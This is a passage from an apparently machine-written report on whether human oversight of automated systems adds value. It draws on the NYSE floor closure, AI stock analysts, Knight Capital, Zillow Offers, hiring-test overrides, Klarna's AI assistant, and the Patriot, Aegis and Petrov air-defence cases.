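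Between 2011 and 2018, about 66% of the price change in NYSE auctions reversed overnight, compared with 27% on Nasdaq. This suggests that the NYSE's closing prices were less accurate in normal times. But the 2020 version of *Vestigial Tails?* found no statistically significant change in reversals from the closure. The abstract of the later version, published in *Management Science*, puts more weight on reversals and concludes that evidence from the closure supports a causal link.

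| Measure | Change on the NYSE relative to Nasdaq | Effect of closing the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Bid-ask spread (Brogaard and colleagues) | Wider | Worse |
| Pricing errors (Brogaard and colleagues) | Up 2–6% | Worse |
| Auction volume matched by 3:55 (Hu and Murphy) | Up about 28 percentage points | Better |
| Error in the 3:55 price estimate (Hu and Murphy) | Down about 31% | Better |
| Gap between auction price and last price (Hu and Murphy) | Up 4.0 basis points | Unclear |
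| Overnight reversals (Hu and Murphy, 2020 version) | No significant change | No clear effect |

Most of these results are compatible. Brokers could help investors trade at good prices through the day, while their special access made it harder for others to predict the close. The samples also differ. Hu and Murphy's main sample is S&P 500 companies, whose shares are among the easiest to trade by computer, so brokers may have less to offer there than in smaller stocks.

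Roesch says that auction quality worsened during the closure, while Hu and Murphy say that it generally improved. Different measures of quality can produce this kind of disagreement. Someone who treats any large gap between the auction price and the last price as a fault would conclude that the auction got worse, but not if they counted only gaps that later reverse.

Hu and Murphy also suggest that the brokers' privileges could be part of a bargain. DMM firms have to offer narrow spreads all day, which can be costly, and some of them also have floor trading operations. Privileged access to the closing auction may partly subsidise these firms. Investors would then get narrower spreads during the day in exchange for a less transparent close. In that case, it would be wrong to count the narrower spreads as a benefit of human traders without also counting the drawbacks of the privileges.

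### What the exchange gains from its floor

The NYSE profits directly from the floor. A D-Order can cost more than twice as much as an ordinary auction order, and Hu and Murphy estimate that D-Orders brought in $52 million to $101 million in 2018. The exchange reportedly earned $149 million from all its auction fees that year, more than half of its revenue from trading.

NYSE has a reason to present the floor in a good light. Ten days after the first brokers returned, it published an analysis (NYSE, 2020) in which auctions with more broker participation often had smaller gaps between the closing price and the average price over the previous two minutes. The analysis cited Brogaard and colleagues in support. But the auctions with high participation were usually smaller, so they may have differed in other ways. The analysis also did not check whether the price reversed the next day.

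NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) reports that after DMMs returned in January 2021 from a second spell of remote work, auctions that restarted trading after a halt set prices closer to those that followed. The exchange credited human judgment, but market volume and volatility rose at the same time, and the analysis has no comparison group.

Even so, the NYSE chose to reopen its floor when its fully electronic market was working. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, no US exchange operator had a major technical failure during the closures, despite record volumes, and all of them reported better first-quarter profits than analysts expected. A private company can therefore find it profitable to keep people after automating their work. But much of that profit came from a privilege in the exchange's own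 rules. If the exchange let every investor's computer submit late orders directly, clients might have much less reason to pay a broker.

### Forecasting share prices

Speed matters less in forecasting stock prices than in trading. Analysts study companies and publish target prices, often months ahead, so they have time to use what they know.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an "AI analyst" to compete with human analysts at predicting year-end share prices. For each human forecast, they gave the machine public information available just before the forecast date, including company accounts, industry data, economic statistics and the text of company filings, but no analysts' forecasts. The machine combined several learning methods, such as decision trees and a neural network, and trained on the previous five years to predict the next.

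The machine's forecasts were closer to the actual price than 53.7% of human forecasts made between 2001 and 2016. A simple statistical model beat only 19.3% of them. A portfolio that traded on the machine's forecasts whenever they differed from the median analyst's earned 0.84–0.92% a month more than standard risk factors would explain, or about 10–11% a year.

Cao and colleagues kept improving the machine until they were confident that it could beat human analysts as a group, so its victory was partly a result of how they designed the study. They were more interested in where each side did better. The machine had the advantage when there was a lot of public information to process. People did better with companies that were small, whose shares seldom traded, or whose value lay in intangible assets such as patents or brands. People were also more likely to win when an industry was in distress,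 because the machine had few comparable downturns to learn from.

The researchers then added the analysts' forecasts to the machine's inputs. The combined model beat 57.3% of human forecasts, up from 53.7%, and outperformed the machine alone in every year. In a 2024 revision, Cao and colleagues report that adding the human forecasts also substantially reduced extreme errors. This may matter more to an investor than the gain in average performance, since one disastrous forecast can wipe out the profits from many slightly improved ones.

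The combined model passes the best-of-either test against the machine and against the typical human forecast. But the 57.3% figure comes from a comparison with single forecasts, and the average of many analysts' forecasts is usually harder to beat because individual mistakes partly cancel out. The machine made the final prediction, which the analysts couldn't override, and they may never have known the machine existed. Their forecasts were data that made it more accurate, but they didn't oversee it.

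The analysts' advantage also depended on what data they and the machine had. Investors can now buy information such as satellite images of shops' car parks, which indicate how many customers a retailer has. After such data became available for a company, the analysts covering it improved relative to the machine, which used only public sources. The improvement was concentrated among analysts whose employers had hired many AI specialists. People with access to AI could therefore catch up with a machine that lacked their data, but they could lose some of that advantage if the machine had the same data. The original machine also predates today's language models, which can read far more of the informal information that used to favour people.

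### Returns at hedge funds

Hedge fund returns measure private payoff more directly, because they go to the funds' investors. Systematic funds follow fixed rules with little or no daily human intervention, while managers of discretionary funds use their own judgment. Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017) compared the two types in *Man vs. machine* and found that they performed similarly between 1996 and 2014, after adjusting for other differences.

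In a 2016 draft of the paper, systematic funds outperformed discretionary ones among macro funds, which bet on broad economic trends, but human judgment made almost no difference in share trading. LeCompte summarises the draft's results for 9,137 funds in *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?*. After fees and adjustment for risk, systematic macro funds earned 4.9% a year and discretionary ones 1.6%, a difference of about $330,000 a year on a $10 million investment. Among funds that traded company shares, systematic funds earned 1.1% and discretionary funds 1.2%.

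This comparison is between organisations, so it is weaker evidence than the NYSE closure. Better managers may prefer one type of fund, and discretionary managers can use software for much of their research. People also write the rules for systematic funds, so the results compare daily judgment with judgment exercised in advance. Harvey has advised Man Group, a hedge fund company, since 2005, so he has a connection to the industry he studied. Because the data end in 2014, they provide little evidence about funds that use current AI.

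The results help explain why discretionary funds survived. A fund manager who only matches the performance of a set of automated rules can still keep clients, at least for a while.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The collapse of Knight Capital's trading system in 2012 is a case about oversight, unlike the cases above, in which brokers, analysts and fund managers were supposed to make good trades or predictions. Knight was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure of Knight's router, SMARS, which divided customers' orders into smaller orders and sent them to the market.

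The fault began nine years earlier, in 2003, when Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Nobody noticed that Power Peg would no longer stop on its own if someone switched it on.

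In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new NYSE programme for small investors. Its engineers wrote new code to replace an old feature, Power Peg, and reused Power Peg's switch to turn on the new code. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to do so.

The programme began on 1 August. From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The market opened at 9:30 with the fault still in place.

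Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market however many shares it had already traded. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't have.

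Soon after the opening, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. At the incident's average pace, the position would have passed $2 million in about one second. The monitoring program relied entirely on people to notice problems. It didn't show the limits or sound an alarm, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy.

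Knight's technicians then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers that were working. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, and the SEC later fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In July 2013, Knight's parent company combined with the trading firm GETCO.

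The Knight case does not show that the firm should have left its trading to people. It includes no comparison with human traders, who could not have handled the volume, and people made several of the errors. It also provides little support for having someone watch a fast system. Knight had people on the loop who saw the problem and tried to stop it, but they did not clearly understand what was happening and had no instructions about when to disconnect the router.

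According to the SEC, Knight could have prevented the incident by having someone double-check the installation. This check suits a human reviewer because it happens before the market opens, when there is time to think. Once trading had begun, an automatic limit could have stopped the router far sooner than a person could. The SEC faulted Knight for not having such a limit, under a rule that already required brokers to control these risks.

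Competition doesn't easily explain why Knight went without these checks. Most of the harm fell on Knight itself, so in the terms of the previous section its λ was high. If a second check had cost $1,000 per installation, it would have paid for itself by preventing one such loss in 460,000 installations. But in its risk reviews, Knight never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. After losing $7.5 million to a different faulty system in October 2011, it made only narrow repairs. The firm seems to have overlooked the danger rather than accepted it to save money, so making firms pay for their own errors won't always be enough to make them check.

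### What is left for people to do

Algorithms now dominate trading, and they did some of this work both better and faster than people. In early 2003 the NYSE began to automate the quotes that the predecessors of its designated market makers (DMMs) had published by hand. Algorithmic trading then increased and spreads narrowed, especially for large companies. The number of floor brokers fell from about 2,000 a few decades ago to a few hundred just before the pandemic.

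Nobody could return to checking every order. *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (Basar, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the NYSE had processed more than a trillion messages in a day for the third time. If these all arrived during the six and a half hours of regular trading, they would have averaged over 40 million a second.

People have kept a larger role in the closing auction. According to NYSE figures, D-Orders, which clients can submit only through floor brokers, rose from 34.5% of the auction's volume at the start of 2021 to 42.7% in the third quarter of 2023. Bazinas reports that they had passed 46% by August 2024. The auction accounted for 10.52% of all trading in NYSE-listed stocks, so closing D-Orders made up about 5% of the total. *NYSE Closing Auction* (Lichoulas, 2025) reports that in September 2025, D-Orders were roughly 60% of the orders waiting just before the auction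 in S&P 500 stocks, although some of those would not have been executed.

The floor's growing share of the auction is a poor measure of human judgment. Around four in ten D-Orders in 2024 carried an instruction for the broker to trade at any price, which leaves little to decide except timing. Since August 2025, floor brokers have entered all their D-Orders through software that automates the process. As this software spread, the share of D-Orders arriving in the last ten seconds before the cutoff rose from 4.45% to 13.4%. When a quarter of the brokers returned in May 2020, D-Orders recovered nearly all of their previous share of the auction, so most brokers apparently weren't needed to handle them.

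The exchange has also given brokers less time to change their D-Orders. On 31 July 2026 it began refusing changes in the last minute of trading, rather than only in the last ten seconds, according to PRIA's *NYSE Smooths Out Auction Imbalances with Quick Rule Tweaks* (2026).

The closing auction also faces outside competition, because investors can trade at the closing price without using the exchange that sets it. In one month of late 2025, 22.81% of closing volume traded off exchanges, according to Rosenblatt, a brokerage. Across the whole day, off-exchange trading reached 50.6% of US share volume in 2025, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026). The companies that own the NYSE, Nasdaq and Cboe together handled 45.1% of shares traded in February 2026, according to SIFMA's *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics February 2026* (2026).

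People still have a role in large and unusual trades. When Cboe, another exchange operator, closed its options floor in 2020, some customers couldn't complete their riskiest and most complex orders electronically. Cboe planned to reopen the floor for them, but its chief executive also promised new software that would reproduce the floor's benefits.

On the NYSE floor, brokers still execute "crosses", in which one broker matches a buyer and a seller who have agreed on a price. Brokers used to arrange these trades by talking to other brokers and the designated market maker (DMM). The exchange told the SEC that clients now negotiate the trades before they reach the floor, and that the broker's announcement is heard mainly by the DMM and people standing nearby. In March 2026 the SEC approved a rule that replaces the spoken announcement with an electronic one and removes the DMM from the process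 (Federal Register, 2026). Brogaard and colleagues traced the floor's value to information that people exchange in person, and crosses already involved little of that exchange before the rule change.

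## Do firms profit when staff can overrule pricing, buying and hiring software?

Houses are harder than shares for a computer to price. No two are identical, each is rarely sold, and databases leave out much of what buyers care about, such as the view or the state of the neighbour's garden. Companies called iBuyers still use software to price them. A homeowner answers questions online and soon receives a cash offer. The company buys the house, makes light repairs and resells it.

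The best-known failure in this business is Zillow Offers, which the US property website Zillow ran from 2018 to 2021. Zillow's managers reportedly overruled the software in the months before Zillow Offers collapsed, so the case is partly about what happens when people can override a machine, although estate agents and rival buyers presented the collapse as a victory for local expertise over algorithms.

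### The rise and fall of Zillow Offers

At first, Zillow hired local estate agents to price each house and compared their figure with the software's. Property experts at its Seattle head office then vetted the offer. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Zillow later minimised both jobs to get offers out faster. This cut costs and increased purchases, which mattered to executives because they believed the business could make money only on a very large scale.

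In early 2021 house prices rose faster than Zillow had forecast, so its offers were too low to buy as many homes as it wanted. It then raised its offers and bought more than 3,800 homes in the second quarter, over twice as many as in the first, and 9,680 in the third. It sold only 3,032 that quarter, according to Michigan Public (2021).

Zillow's staff and contractors couldn't renovate houses that quickly. The median house that Zillow sold in March had been on its books for about 50 days. By October the median was 84 days, and Zillow had to pay interest, tax and insurance throughout. Analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, examined a sample of Zillow's listings that autumn and found that two-thirds had asking prices below what Zillow had paid.

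On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the stated value of its houses by $304 million and expected to lose another $240–265 million, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. The division lost $422 million before tax for the quarter, on revenue of $1.2 billion. Tomasz Piskorski, an economist writing for Columbia Business School, puts Zillow's total losses from buying homes at nearly $900 million.

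### Did the software overpay, or did the managers?

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. Lambert (2022), in *Zillow's $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster*, also blames the algorithm and gives the example of a house near Cincinnati. Its owners had listed it for $338,500. Zillow bought it for $350,000, failed to resell it at $366,000 and sold it three months later for $329,000, losing $21,000 before costs. Zillow overpaid, but these prices don't show whether the software overvalued the house or somebody added to the software's figure.

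There is some evidence that Zillow's managers chose to bid more for houses than its software said they were worth. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that Zillow planned to offer well above the value its algorithm and analysts had chosen, according to an extract in Views by the Bay's *Zillow, (Dis) Continued* (2021). Staff called the plan Project Ketchup because it was meant to help Zillow catch up with its larger rival, Opendoor. Amit Seru, a finance professor at Stanford, also says that Zillow bid more for standard houses than its own model predicted they were worth (Kiger, 2021, *Flip Flop*).

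Investors who sued Zillow alleged that purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, according to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). The allegation is unproven, and if the court approves the settlement, there will be no trial to establish who set the prices.

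An extra 7% on the purchase price is more than an iBuyer's typical markup of about 5%. An iBuyer might buy a house for $333,000 and sell it for $350,000. Paying 7% more would raise the purchase price to about $356,000, turning a $17,000 gain into a $6,000 loss before fees and costs.

Some increase was reasonable, because the software's offers had been too low. But the alleged increases were systematic, so they didn't depend on anyone knowing more than the software about a particular house. They also helped meet the goal Zillow gave investors of buying 5,000 homes a month. A manager who has to meet that goal has a reason to raise offers whether or not the software has undervalued the homes.

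If these accounts are right, Zillow cut back the people who judged individual houses and then let other people overrule both the software and the remaining analysts. Nobody ran the software by itself on a comparable set of houses, so it's impossible to tell how much of the loss each decision caused. The case is therefore poor evidence either that people price houses better than machines or that Zillow should have trusted its algorithm.

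### Rivals that kept human checks

Several of Zillow's competitors kept more people involved. The Real Deal's *Humans vs machines* reports that at RedfinNow, the iBuying arm of the brokerage Redfin, specialists reviewed the price comparisons behind every offer and licensed inspectors visited every home. Opendoor employed property professionals on its pricing teams. Orchard, which lends against the value of a customer's old home, used software for about 70% of valuations and passed the rest to people, for example when there were too few similar homes to compare.

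Redfin also began making more cautious offers in March 2021, shortly before Zillow raised its own. This looks like good judgment, but Redfin still closed its home-buying business in 2022.

Opendoor and Offerpad, another iBuyer, also lost money in the quarter that led Zillow to close Zillow Offers. Opendoor bought about 15,000 homes that quarter, far more than Zillow, but its net loss was $57 million, compared with Zillow's $422 million. Human checks may be part of the reason. But Opendoor had also been in the business longer and had fewer problems with renovations, so comparing the companies can't isolate the effect of human checks.

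Opendoor has since moved towards automation. Its chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, said in February 2026 that AI had let the company expand its coverage from about a third of homeowners to nearly all in the mainland United States without pricing carelessly (RISMedia, *Opendoor Positive on Achieving Goals Despite Mixed Earnings Report*, 2026). Opendoor bought 1,706 homes in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1,169 the quarter before (Real Estate News, 2026).

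The financial results have been less impressive so far. In the second quarter of 2026, Opendoor's revenue was 43.7% lower than a year earlier, and its operating loss grew from 0.8% to 16.3% of revenue, according to StockStory's *Opendoor (NASDAQ:OPEN) Reports Sales Below Analyst Estimates In Q2 CY2026 Earnings* (2026). Opendoor's *Q4 2025 Open House* (2026) set a target of breaking even, on an adjusted measure, by the end of 2026. Companies in this industry have lost money both with human checks and with much more automation, which suggests that something else makes it hard to profit from buying and selling houses.

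### Why houses are hard to trade by algorithm

In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) attribute the difficulty to adverse selection, which occurs when the people most eager to accept an offer are those with the worst goods. Suppose a group of houses look identical in the data, but half are worth $300,000 and half are worth $340,000 because they have a better view. The software offers every owner $320,000, the average value. Owners with the better view refuse, so the company buys only the cheaper houses and loses $20,000 on each, even though the software's estimates are unbiased.

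Raising every offer makes this worse. If the company adds 7%, it offers $342,400 and both groups accept. It buys twice as many houses, but they are still worth $320,000 on average, so it now loses $22,400 on each. A local agent who could see the view would fix the problem by making a different offer to each group.

iBuyers seem to know about the danger. Buchak and colleagues studied their transactions from 2013 to 2018 and found that they avoided the quarter of houses that were hardest to price from data. They earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price houses that they did buy.

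An obvious solution is to send someone to look at every house before making an offer, but the delay could lose iBuyers most of their purchases. People who sell to iBuyers accept about 3.6% less than similar houses fetch, or around $9,000, mainly because they want to move quickly. In Buchak and colleagues' model of the market, iBuyers complete a purchase in 15 days and win about 5% of sales. An equally accurate buyer who took ten days longer would win less than 1%, and an equally fast buyer with cruder valuations would win less than 2%.

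In the reviewer rule from earlier in this report, the cost of delay, d, is therefore large enough here to rule out slow human checks, but not all human checks. A specialist can review a list of comparable sales in much less than ten days, and the model doesn't estimate the value of such a check.

The model also implies that Zillow picked a bad time to expand. When ordinary sales take only about 30 days, owners of good houses have little reason to accept a discount for speed. In the model, the iBuyers' market share then falls almost to zero, and about 80% of the houses their software rates as good are not. The real market was close to that speed in June 2021, when the typical listing found a buyer in under 30 days in 67% of US metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier.

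Buchak and colleagues conclude that iBuyers should have bought fewer houses in these conditions, and they decline to speculate about why Zillow bought more. Their model was fitted to calmer years, so the exact percentages may be off. But if they are right about the direction, Zillow needed someone to question the purchasing target, which even an agent with good judgment can't do by checking one house at a time.

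### Merchants who overruled a stocking tool

Unlike the Zillow case, Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (2020) has a control group. It took place at a retailer of replacement car parts that had a tool for recommending which parts to stock, based on sales data. The retailer's merchants, the staff responsible for the product range, could override the recommendations if they thought they knew better.

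The experiment measured profit directly, rather than accuracy, and compared results when merchants could override the tool with results when its recommendations stood. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. On products that would have earned $1 million under the tool alone, that is a loss of about $58,000, plus the cost of the merchants' time.

Overrides raised profits on parts whose sales were still growing, but lowered them on mature and declining parts. A plausible explanation is that growing products have a short sales history, so the tool has little data to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars are becoming popular. For older parts, the tool has years of data, so a merchant who disagrees with it is more likely to be wrong.

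The retailer could therefore earn more by letting merchants override the tool only on growing products than by giving them full discretion or none. It would then be keeping some people in the decision for purely commercial reasons. But the gain comes from merchants improving the decisions, and the experiment doesn't measure their value as overseers. It also covers only one retailer, and a better forecasting tool might need less help with new parts.

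### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hiring managers can meet applicants, which gives them an advantage that merchants lack. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) investigated whether this helps at 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers could see the ratings but were free to ignore them.

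The firms introduced the test at different places and times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed in the job about 15% longer. This matters to firms with high turnover, which must recruit and train a replacement each time somebody leaves.

The researchers then looked at exceptions, where a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant was available, such as a yellow applicant over a green one. Among managers who faced similar applicants, those who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. Exceptions should have led to better results if managers had good information that the test missed.

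Managers might have overruled the test to hire more productive workers, even if those workers would leave sooner. The researchers checked output per hour where they had the data and found no sign of this. They conclude that managers often overruled the test because of bias or error.

This is weaker evidence than the retail experiment, because nobody assigned managers at random to make more or fewer exceptions, and those who made more may have been worse at keeping staff. No firm hired by test score alone. The 15% improvement came from managers who used the test, so the study supports limiting their exceptions but can't show that a firm would do better by hiring without managers.

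In a newer experiment, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel automated a different part of the manager's job, the interview. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made the hiring decision in every group. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more of the applicants were hired and still in the job after 30 days.

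Recruiters therefore made better use of interviews they hadn't conducted. The firm gained by automating the interviews while leaving the hiring decisions to recruiters. But the experiment had no group in which software also made the decisions, so it doesn't show whether the recruiters' judgment added anything.

### Klarna brings back human customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, automated much of its customer service and then partly reversed course. In February 2024 it reported that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna estimated that this was the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and were about as satisfied as with human staff. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

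In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting remote staff with flexible hours, starting with a very small pilot, so that customers could always reach a person.

Klarna kept the assistant and continued to expand its use, although many reports said it was abandoning AI. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700, and had saved $60 million. Under the policy Klarna announced that year, AI handles most enquiries, and customers can still speak to a person if they ask.

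Klarna didn't publish a measure of how far quality had fallen, or a trial comparing customers who could reach a person with customers who couldn't. Its early satisfaction scores aren't enough to judge quality either, because equal scores wouldn't mean equal service if the assistant handled simple questions and left the disputes to people. The company evidently thinks human help is worth paying for, perhaps because it keeps customers who would otherwise leave, but it hasn't reported whether the extra revenue covers the wages.

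## Has human judgment made automated weapons perform better?

Klarna could answer some customers more slowly without losing them, but an air defence crew that takes too long to fire at an incoming missile may be killed. Air defence is therefore where we would most expect the need for speed to force people out of the decision.

Since the 1980s, the US Army and Navy have each had an air defence system that can fire by itself. The Army's land-based Patriot and the Navy's ship-based Aegis both use radar to find aircraft and missiles, tell friends from enemies and guide interceptors to their targets. By 2002, as Kahn and colleagues describe, the Army's guidance made automatic firing the default for Patriot, while the Navy trained Aegis crews to make the decisions themselves.

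### What each mode leaves to the crew

Both systems first follow an object on radar, which produces a "track". The system or its crew then has to determine whose aircraft or missile it is and whether to fire. Clues include the track's position and speed, and the reply to an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) signal, a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

| Task | Patriot mode | Aegis mode | What the crew does |
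|---|---|---|---|
| Identify tracks by hand | Manual identification | Manual identification | Labels each track friend, hostile or unknown |
| Identify tracks automatically | Automatic identification | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines | Works from the machine's labels |
| Pick out threats | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine | Decides whether to fire |
| Fire | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine | Can halt the attack |

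Suppose a fast object approaches and doesn't answer the IFF signal. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer marks it as a threat and waits for the crew to decide whether to fire, so the crew is "in the loop". In automatic mode, the computer fires unless someone stops it, so the crew is "on the loop". Aegis has equivalents of both modes.

Aegis crews can also automate parts of the identification work separately. For example, they can have the system send IFF queries only within a certain area or remove tracks that look like bad weather. Patriot's automatic mode, by contrast, was mostly all or nothing, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He found that operators in this mode had few ways to influence what the system did once it had begun an attack.

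### How the Army came to trust automatic mode

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer controlled most of the fighting once a person authorized it to start. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a nuclear war, in which few friendly aircraft would be in the way and people would accept large risks. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where there are more objects and they are harder to tell apart.

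The Army knew about this problem. When it introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But the Army later upgraded Patriot to stop short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for a person to manage each step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot didn't shoot any down. The Army left the war with great confidence in the system.

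In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about automatic mode, but he failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. Reviewers later criticised that training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgment.

After the machine performed well in one war, the Army trusted it more and trained its supervisors less. In terms of the reviewer rule, that good record led the Army to underestimate q, the errors a person could prevent, and the training cuts then lowered q itself.

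### The shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, so the rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence.

Commanders then tried to add a human check. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that it could track a target without firing until someone made a launcher ready. This turned a system that crews supervised into one that needed their approval. The check failed in the F-18 incident, which Hawley reconstructs as follows:

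1. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist.
2. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to be made ready. The director meant only to prepare for a possible attack.
3. The units below were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
4. The interceptor switched on its own sensor as it neared the expected target. There was no missile to find, but it found the F-18.

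The tactical director had unknowingly approved the attack. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair, because the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

Hawley counts these two shootdowns among 11 engagements, which gives the often-quoted error rate of 18%. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The 18% helps in judging how far to trust a Patriot that has just fired, but it isn't the chance that a passing friendly aircraft will be shot down. Allied aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the invasion, so Patriot shot down a tiny share of the friendly aircraft it could have attacked.

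Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. The incidents therefore don't give the error rate of a machine working alone, either. Hawley's explanation is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". The crew has the authority to refuse an attack but no basis for doing so, because everything it knows about the track comes from the machine.

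Hawley doubts that better training, the obvious remedy, is enough. A general once asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley now considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, because they have to stay alert for long periods and understand the wider situation well enough to know when to step in.

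The Army responded to the shootdowns by adding more supervision to decisions about firing and teaching crews to question the system's labels, though it didn't make training much longer. The Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from an Air Force controller. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

After two serious mistakes, the Army returned a decision it had automated to people. The change could have been dangerous, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get approval to intercept it. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the Patriot units, so the restrictions were never tested against the threat that had led the Army to use automatic mode.

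### The crew that misread a correct display

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes used Aegis to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis worked correctly. It showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards the ship.

The crew was under great stress. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The crew apparently saw evidence of an attack because they expected one. This is the reverse of automation bias, because the sailors would have made a better decision by relying on the machine.

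In its automatic firing mode, Aegis fires on anything that meets conditions its crew has set. It might still have shot down the airliner in that mode, because a crew that expected an attack might have set those conditions too broadly.

The Navy preferred human decisions, but its crews didn't always wait until they were sure. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that IFF equipment could malfunction and told them to send aircraft to inspect an unidentified contact if possible. If time was short and the contact gave no correct reply, they had to assume it was an enemy. A person following that instruction would fire on a friendly aircraft with a broken radio, just as a machine would.

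### Why the two records don't give comparable error rates

Under the Army's approach, two aircraft were wrongly attacked in 11 engagements, a rate of 18%. There is no comparable rate for the Navy's approach, because the Vincennes's attack on an airliner is a single incident with no matching number of correct Aegis engagements. Counting deaths would favour the Army, with three against the Navy's 290, but only because an airliner carries more people than a fighter jet.

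The crews also faced different problems. Patriot units in 2003 were expecting ballistic missiles, which leave little time to decide. The Vincennes was fighting at sea near a civilian air route, and it fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Two equally skilled crews with the same equipment would probably have made different numbers of mistakes in these two situations.

Like the car crash records described earlier, both records also leave out the times when a person stopped the machine, rightly or wrongly.

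A fair test would replay the same recorded radar tracks to crews who must approve each shot, crews who can only stop a shot, and the machine by itself. Without such a test, the two cases show how human supervision can fail, but not which approach fails less often. Both services have used their systems for decades, and Kahn and colleagues consider both systems largely successful.

### One officer's judgment in 1983

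The best-known case of a person correctly doubting an automated military system is Stanislav Petrov's. He was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983, when its satellite system signalled that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warnings.

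Petrov had information that the satellite system didn't use. He reasoned the United States wouldn't begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew the system was new, didn't fully trust it, and had no confirmation of the launches from ground radars. He later said he had been far from certain.

Petrov's decision is strong evidence that human judgment can catch a disastrous error, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Estimating a rate would require knowing how other officers responded to similar alarms, and whether officers who dismiss false alarms would recognise a real attack, which has never happened. Petrov also didn't control any missiles. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, the Soviet leadership might still have waited for more evidence.

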